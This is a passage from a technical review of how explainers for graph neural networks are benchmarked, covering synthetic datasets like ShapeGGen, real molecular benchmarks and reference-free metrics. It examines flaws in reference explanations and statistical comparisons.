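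The Infection task, which Longa and colleagues adapted from Faber and colleagues, uses a directed ER graph with 1,000 nodes, an edge probability of 0.004 and 50 randomly chosen infected nodes. One class consists of nodes that no infected node can reach within two steps, which should be about 39% of all nodes. Because this label depends on the absence of infected nodes in the neighbourhood, the reference explanation has to include every path of up to two steps that leads to the node. All the architectures except GCN had poor explanations for this class.

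Longa and colleagues ranked explainers using only the class with the best score for each combination of dataset, model and explainer, so a high rank does not imply that an explainer works for the default class. SubgraphX, which searches for important connected subgraphs, had the best average rank for graph classification, and GNNExplainer had the best for node classification.

### Whether ShapeGGen solves these problems

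ShapeGGen, which Agarwal and colleagues built to avoid such problems, generates one large graph for node classification. Their main dataset, SG-Base, starts with 1,200 houses, and the generator proceeds as follows:

1. Attach new nodes to each house, with one edge each and a preference for nodes of high degree, until each piece has about 11 nodes on average.
2. Join some of the pieces with extra edges, but reject any edge that would give a node more than two houses among its neighbours.
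3. Label each node by whether its neighbours belong to one house or two.
4. Give each node 11 features, of which four depend on its label and the rest are noise.

The reference explanation consists of the house nodes near the node in question, the edges connecting them to each other and to that node, and the four informative features. The label depends on a count, which is harder to guess from a single house than the roles in BA-Shapes are. Agarwal and colleagues also score random explanations, which shows when a reference is too easy to match.

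But the design doesn't ensure that the model uses the houses. The generator derives the four informative features from the label, so a model could predict the label from them and ignore the edges. A faithful explainer would then give the houses low scores and fail the structural part of the test. The features and the houses are redundant evidence, one of the problems ShapeGGen was meant to avoid.

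Degree remains a clue to a node's class as well. A node can have a second house among its neighbours only if an extra edge connects it to another piece, so nodes in this class tend to have more edges. Degree also helps to locate the houses. Each node needs at least one house among its neighbours, so every added node must attach directly to a house. Before the pieces are joined, an added node has one edge and a house node has 3.6 on average. Choosing the nodes with the most edges should beat a random explanation, so it would be a more demanding baseline.

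The reference, which is treated as the correct answer, may also include houses that don't affect the label. The label depends on the houses among a node's immediate neighbours, but the reference covers every house node within three steps because the models have three layers.

The results for node scores on SG-Base are consistent with these doubts. The table shows the Jaccard index with the reference, where higher is better, and the unfaithfulness score from the first section, where lower is better:

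| Explainer | Agreement with the reference | Unfaithfulness |
|---|---|---|
| SubgraphX | 0.324 | 0.254 |
| GradCAM | 0.222 | 0.452 |
| Guided backpropagation | 0.194 | 0.557 |
| PGExplainer | 0.194 | 0.557 |
| Gradients | 0.193 | 0.392 |
| Random scores | 0.148 | 0.579 |
| Integrated gradients | 0.142 | 0.545 |
| PGMExplainer | 0.133 | 0.541 |
| GNNExplainer | 0.102 | 0.534 |

GNNExplainer, PGMExplainer and integrated gradients agreed with the reference less than random scores did, but were slightly more faithful to the model. This could happen if the model relied partly on something other than the houses. However, the differences in faithfulness are small, and these explainers may just be weak. SubgraphX was best by both measures, which suggests that the houses mattered to the model to some extent.

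The shuffling test from the previous section could settle part of this question. If shuffling the four informative features among the nodes did not reduce accuracy, the houses would be a more credible reference.

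## How far the results carry over to real networks

Tests on random graphs are most useful if they help predict how explainers behave on real data. An explainer's failure on random graphs might carry over to real networks, and so might its success. Either inference could hold without the other, so each needs its own argument.

### Does failure predict failure?

Random graphs seem to be the easy case, because the experimenter knows how the classes differ and the model can classify every graph correctly. Cvetković and Mitrović Dankulov found that feature scores depend on the random seed even on these graphs, so the scores seem unlikely to become stable on messier data.

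A task that is easy for the model can be hard for the explainer. All four input features differ between Erdős–Rényi (ER) and Barabási–Albert (BA) graphs, so models that tell them apart perfectly can rely on different features. If a label instead depends only on whether a molecule contains a boron atom, it has one cause in one place, and an explainer that failed on random graphs might still find it.

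Whether a failure carries over to real networks therefore depends on its cause. A fault in the explainer's own procedure carries over to any data that triggers it. For example, when each node has its own feature scores, PyG's GNNExplainer gives a score of zero to any feature whose value is 0, not just to clustering coefficients. In Cora, a citation network that *GraphFramEx* uses, each paper has 1,433 features recording which words it contains, and most of them are 0. A model could use the absence of a word, but this explainer would still give that word a score of zero. By contrast, instability caused by interchangeable features should carry over only to data with similarly interchangeable features.

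A failure on random graphs also doesn't show how common such failures are on real data.

### Does success predict success?

The inference from success on random graphs to success on real networks is weaker, because real data can be difficult in ways the test did not cover. An explainer can also succeed for the wrong reason. If the planted pattern always surrounds the node in question, a method that always selects nearby edges will do well whatever the model has learned.

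Random-graph tests usually lack several things that matter in real data, including informative node attributes. In the planted-pattern datasets of *GraphFramEx*, all nodes have identical feature values. *GraphFramEx* also uses a network of eBay transactions, each with 114 features, some of which may indicate fraud even without the edges.

Real models also make mistakes, and the GCNs in *GraphFramEx* had accuracies from 28.6% to 92.6% on ten real datasets. When a prediction is wrong, explaining the model is a different task from explaining the true label. On five of these datasets, explainers generally scored lower for wrong predictions than for correct ones. Only Saliency, which measures how strongly the output responds to small changes in a node's features, could still explain the model when it was wrong. This difference between wrong and correct predictions can't be measured in a test where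 every prediction is correct.

In real graphs, a small part of the graph can determine the label. In MUTAG, for example, one NO₂ group on a carbon ring counts as a sufficient explanation, whereas the difference between ER and BA graphs is spread over hundreds of nodes. Planting patterns in random graphs does give labels a local cause, but the patterns are usually only one or two simple shapes.

Molecules also vary in size, whereas the ER and BA graphs all have 300 nodes and all dk graphs of one network have the same size. Larger molecules tend to have more rings, so a model that has to recognise molecules with many rings could partly rely on the number of atoms.

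The parts of a real network depend on one another, whereas the edges of an ER graph are almost independent. In the eBay network, transactions that use the same stolen payment token all link to that token, so frauds tend to occur together. Some transaction features also summarise information from neighbouring nodes, so an explainer could reasonably attribute a prediction to either the features or the edges.

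### The dispute over power laws

BA graphs became a common stand-in for real networks partly because many researchers believed that real degree distributions follow power laws. Others dispute this.

In *Scale-free networks are rare*, Broido and Clauset (2019) fitted a power law to the upper part of the degree distribution of almost 1,000 networks. They checked whether each fit was plausible and compared it with alternatives such as the log-normal distribution, in which the logarithm of the degree follows a bell curve. Only 4% of the networks met the strongest criteria for scale-free structure, and for most networks a log-normal distribution fitted at least as well as a power law. Social networks were at best weakly scale-free, while a few technological and biological networks were strongly scale-free.

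Voitalov and colleagues (2019), in *Scale-free networks well done*, object that nobody should expect real data to follow a pure power law. They use a broader definition:

$$P(k) = \ell(k)\,k^{-\gamma}, \qquad \frac{\ell(ck)}{\ell(k)} \to 1 \ \text{ as } k \to \infty \text{ for every fixed } c > 0$$

The factor ℓ(*k*) allows for deviations that fade at high degrees. By this definition, they find, scale-free networks are not rare. Even the BA model needs the factor. For *m* = 3, its exact distribution is 24/*k*³ multiplied by *k*²/((*k* + 1)(*k* + 2)), which is 0.45 at degree 3 and 0.94 at degree 50. (Broido and Clauset allow for deviations at low degrees by fitting only the tail.)

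Holme (2019), in *Rare and everywhere*, attributes much of the disagreement to terminology. A power law is a clear concept in a simple model of unlimited size, but a less clear one in finite systems shaped by many forces.

The dispute over power laws has limited relevance to testing explainers, because a graph with 300 nodes is too small to show a clean power law, and a model can use hubs whichever distribution produced them. A bigger problem may be that BA graphs have little clustering and that their largest core number is the lowest possible for their number of edges. Neither property follows from a power law, so settling the dispute would not show that BA graphs are realistic.

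### Randomised networks as a step towards realism

The dk graphs avoid the dispute because they take their degrees from a real network, but the classes are still artificial. Nobody outside such an experiment needs to tell 1k from 2k graphs, and the label describes how a program altered the network rather than a property such as toxicity or fraud.

The graphs in each family also all derive from one network. The 1,200 dk graphs of Cvetković and Mitrović Dankulov are enough for studying random versions of their four networks, but the sample size for claims about networks in general is four. The similar feature scores they found across those networks are four observations from one research design.

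A stricter test would be to train one model on 1k and 2k graphs of three networks and apply it to the fourth. The model could not rely on values that are the same in all 2k graphs of one network. If it still classified the graphs correctly, the experimenter could check whether its feature scores stayed unchanged.

### A ranking that changed on real data

*GraphFramEx* directly compares synthetic and real data. It tests twelve explainers on GCNs that classify nodes, using five planted-pattern datasets and the ten real ones. The explainers had to explain 100 nodes in each dataset, and the main results use the ten highest-scoring edges.

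The main measure combines the two fidelity scores from the section on why explanations vary, but it counts changed predictions instead of changes in probability:

$$\mathrm{charact} = \frac{2\,\mathrm{Fid}_+\,(1-\mathrm{Fid}_-)}{\mathrm{Fid}_+ + (1-\mathrm{Fid}_-)}$$

The characterization score is high only if the explanation alone preserves the prediction and removing it changes the prediction. If the first happens in 90% of cases and the second in 10%, the score is 0.18.

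Personalised PageRank, which scores edges using a random walk that keeps returning to the node being explained, was the best explainer on the planted patterns. Because it doesn't use the model, its success shows that the correct answer was easy to guess from the graph and can't come from faithfulness to the model.

For PageRank and Saliency, results on the planted-pattern datasets did not predict results on the real ones. PageRank lost its lead. The edges it selected were often enough to preserve a prediction, but removing them changed no more than 60% of predictions in any setting. Saliency had the highest overall score on the real datasets, although it had been among the least accurate explainers on every planted-pattern dataset.

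The comparison does not isolate the cause of the change, because the real datasets had informative features and less accurate models, while on the synthetic ones the explainers only had to explain nodes inside a pattern. The synthetic datasets' constant features probably put Saliency at a disadvantage, since it measures the model's response to features.

Saliency's lead did not carry over to the eBay network either. This network has 288,853 nodes, and 1.48% of its 207,749 transactions are fraudulent. GNNExplainer was by far the best at explaining correctly detected frauds. *GraphFramEx* attributes this to GNNExplainer scoring edges and features separately, whereas Saliency derives its edge scores directly from its feature scores.

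### Molecules with known patterns

Real graphs can have known correct explanations if the experimenter defines the label by a chemical structure. *B-XAIC Dataset* (Proszewska, Danel and Rymarczyk, 2025) does this for 50,000 molecules from ChEMBL, a public database of compounds with drug-like properties. The molecules have about 35 atoms on average. In one of the seven tasks, a molecule has a positive label if it contains boron, and the boron atom is the correct explanation.

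The table shows the F1 scores, which combine precision and recall, of two architectures in percent. The last column roughly estimates the score of a model that gives every molecule the more common label. It assumes that the F1 scores are averages over the two classes, weighted by class size, which fits several of the published results.

| Structure to detect | Positive molecules | GCN | GIN | Constant answer |
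|---|---|---|---|---|
| Boron | 2.2% | 99.9 | 100.0 | 96.7 |
| Phosphorus | 12.8% | 100.0 | 100.0 | 81.3 |
| Any halogen | 56.5% | 99.8 | 99.9 | 40.7 |
| Indole (two fused rings) | 36.9% | 88.3 | 98.3 | 48.8 |
| PAINS (structures that often cause false alarms in drug screening) | 32.9% | 79.9 | 92.9 | 53.9 |
| More than four rings | 30.1% | 87.3 | 99.6 | 57.6 |
| A ring with more than six atoms | 5.5% | 91.3 | 93.0 | 91.8 |

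Proszewska and colleagues concentrate on the GIN and write that it scores above 98% on every task, but their results show about 93% for PAINS and large rings. For large rings, that is barely better than always answering no. We can hardly expect an explainer to find large rings in a model that may not detect them.

For positive molecules, which contain the target structure, explainers were scored on how well they ranked the correct atoms, using ROC AUC. If the structure is absent, no atom should stand out, so an explanation passes if none of its scores is an outlier. Averaged over all tasks, Saliency reached an AUC of 0.82 and passed 52% of the time. GNNExplainer passed 69% of the time, but its AUC was only 0.54, close to chance. Gradient-based methods were generally better at locating the structure but also tended to highlight atoms when it was absent.

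The average of the two measures is a poor guide to an explainer's quality. An explainer that gave every atom the same score would be useless, but it would never produce an outlier and would have an AUC of 0.5, for an average of 0.75. Saliency had the best average of the real explainers for atoms, at 0.67.

Explainers performed worst on the two ring tasks, but for ring counting the reference may be wrong. A connected molecule with *N* atoms and *M* bonds has *M* − *N* + 1 independent rings. Naphthalene has 10 carbon atoms and 11 bonds between them, so it has two rings. An atom with *k* neighbours contributes *k*/2 − 1 to *M* − *N*, so a GIN that sums over all atoms could count rings without locating any.

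In such a model, atoms with three neighbours would contribute ½, atoms with two would contribute nothing, and atoms at the end of a chain would contribute −½. A faithful explanation would highlight branching points and ignore many of the ring atoms. Whether the GIN worked this way is unknown, but it would be consistent with near-perfect accuracy and poor explanation scores. Proszewska and colleagues acknowledge that they cannot guarantee that their models use the intended chemistry, so a low score may result from a flaw in either the explainer or the model.

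### How many datasets a comparison needs

Fontanesi, Micheli and colleagues (2025), in *A method for the systematic generation of graph XAI benchmarks*, start from molecules with ordinary labels, such as activity against a type of cancer cell, and search for a pattern that can serve as the answer:

1. Relabel the atoms with the Weisfeiler–Leman test. After three rounds, for example, an atom's label reflects its surroundings within three steps.
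2. Find a label that is much more common in one class than in the other.
3. Discard every molecule that breaks the rule that this label occurs in one class only.
4. Use the atoms with this label, together with their surroundings, as the correct explanation.

Some datasets have such a pattern for each class. These datasets combine real molecules with an artificial rule. The patterns may have no chemical meaning, but a message-passing network can in principle detect them.

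The collection, OpenGraphXAI, has 15 datasets with 901 to 5,872 molecules each. They are not fully independent, since six of them come from just two sources. (The text counts 11 sources, but the list of datasets names ten.)

Fontanesi and colleagues trained GINs on these datasets and compared four explainers against random scores. Class activation mapping (CAM) came first on 13 of the 15 datasets. CAM works only for models that add up the node vectors and pass the total to a linear output layer. The output is then a sum with one term per node, and CAM reports those terms.

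They also tested how many datasets such a comparison needs. The Friedman test checks whether explainers rank more consistently across datasets than expected by chance. With fewer than seven datasets, the result was not significant at the 1% level. With all 15, the probability of such consistency arising by chance was below one in ten million.

A follow-up test, the Nemenyi test, determines which explainers differ from each other. For five methods and *n* datasets, two mean ranks differ significantly at the 5% level if the gap between them is at least

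$$2.728\sqrt{\frac{5 \times 6}{6n}}$$

With four datasets, the average ranks of two methods must differ by 3.05 for the difference to be detected, and the largest possible gap among five methods is 4. A comparison on four networks could therefore detect a difference only if one method ranked far above the other on nearly every network.

Fontanesi and colleagues conclude that CAM is significantly better than the other explainers, and that none of the others differs significantly from random scores. This depends on what counts as one observation. Five datasets have a correct answer for each class, so there are 20 sets of results. The table shows mean ranks calculated from the published averages, first with all 20 counted separately and then with one result per dataset:

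| Explainer | Mean AUC | Mean rank, 20 results | Mean rank, 15 datasets |
|---|---|---|---|
| CAM | 0.85 | 1.15 | 1.07 |
| Integrated gradients | 0.66 | 2.55 | 2.33 |
| GNNExplainer | 0.55 | 3.05 | 2.93 |
| Random scores | 0.49 | 3.80 | 4.07 |
| Saliency | 0.31 | 4.45 | 4.60 |
| Gap needed for significance | | 1.36 | 1.58 |

With 20 results, CAM is significantly better than integrated gradients, which don't differ significantly from random scores. With 15, CAM's lead over integrated gradients is no longer significant, but integrated gradients are significantly better than random scores. Using 15 results is more cautious because both classes of a dataset share the same model.

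Saliency's scores can contain information even though it ranked low. On one dataset its AUC was 0.018, so the atoms in the pattern almost always scored lower than the rest. Reversing the order would give an AUC of 0.982.

Even in real molecules, a known pattern may be the wrong reference for judging an explanation. In the charlie dataset, a single type of atom identifies one class, while the pattern for the other extends three steps from its centre. The GIN had only one layer, so it could not have recognised the whole larger pattern, yet it classified every molecule correctly. It could have done so by checking for the single atom and predicting the other class when it was absent. CAM's AUC for the larger pattern was 0.60, its lowest in the collection.

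An explainer's scores can differ widely even between two molecular benchmarks. GNNExplainer had an average AUC of about 0.55 on both, but Saliency scored 0.82 in the tests of Proszewska and colleagues and 0.31 here. Both benchmarks used GINs and scored atoms against a known structure. The change from random to real graphs is therefore not the only reason results may fail to carry over.

### Testing explainers on the data at hand

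If rankings do not carry over reliably, users have to test explainers on their own models and data, usually without a known correct explanation to compare against. Two evaluation frameworks from 2026 address this problem.

Proszewska and Siddharth (2026), in *AIMing for Standardised Explainability Evaluation in GNNs*, propose ten metrics, only two of which need a known answer. Five of the others apply to explanations of single predictions:

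- Sufficiency measures whether the explanation alone preserves the prediction.
- Necessity measures whether the explanation contains only what the prediction needs.
- Two robustness metrics measure whether the explanation survives small changes to nodes or edges that should not matter.
- Consistency measures whether the explanation stays the same under different conditions, such as different random starting values.

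The remaining three concern explanations of the whole model, such as a typical graph that the model has learned to associate with a class. They include checks on whether changes to such a graph also appear in explanations of single predictions.

The framework, called AIM, can compare models as well as explainers. Because importance scores vary in scale between models, Proszewska and Siddharth first use a threshold to turn them into subgraphs. This makes AIM a poor fit for ER and BA graphs, where no particular subgraph explains the class. Its consistency metric still addresses the problem that Cvetković and Mitrović Dankulov found when they changed the seed.

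None of the four measures in *Measuring What Matters*, by Nerini and colleagues, requires known answers. Pertinence is the comparison with random order described in the first section, and random scores get about 0.5. Effective compactness is the number of changes, up to 100, needed to alter the prediction when they are made in the order the explanation gives. Each change either deletes an edge or replaces a feature's value with one from a typical example of another class, which should keep the input more realistic than setting the value to zero. The other two measures are running time and stability, which is the similarity between repeated explanations of the same prediction.

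They tested eight explainers on node and edge tasks, with 100 predictions for each combination of task and dataset. These are some of the averages for node classification:

| Explainer | Pertinence, features | Pertinence, edges | Feature changes needed | Edge deletions needed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Input × gradient | 0.94 | 0.86 | 25.1 | 38.4 |
| Integrated gradients | 0.94 | 0.87 | 25.5 | 37.0 |
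| GNNExplainer | 0.90 | 0.54 | 32.2 | 42.8 |
| Saliency | 0.61 | 0.68 | 50.3 | 42.1 |
| GraphMask | 0.52 | 0.43 | 82.6 | 61.4 |

GNNExplainer's edge scores were little better than random, but its feature scores were almost as good as the best. This is some evidence for the kind of score that Cvetković and Mitrović Dankulov used. However, the evidence comes from classifying nodes, and feature scores may not work as well for classifying whole graphs by four related structural numbers.

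GNNExplainer's stability was also high, at 0.97 for features and 0.96 for edges, but these values do not show that different runs rank the edges similarly. The measure treats each list of scores as a vector, scales it to length 1, and subtracts half the distance between the two vectors from 1. If every score were a random number between 0.45 and 0.55, two runs would order the edges quite differently, yet their stability would be about 0.96. High stability is therefore compatible with the poor agreement on the top ten edges that Kosan and colleagues reported.

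Nerini and colleagues say that stability carries over reliably to new datasets because it depends mainly on the explainer's algorithm. Pertinence and effective compactness need checking again, particularly the number of edge deletions, which varies with node degree. They recommend testing at least 50 to 100 predictions at first and 200 or more before relying on an explainer in production. Their software is proprietary, so others would have to implement the measures from the published descriptions.
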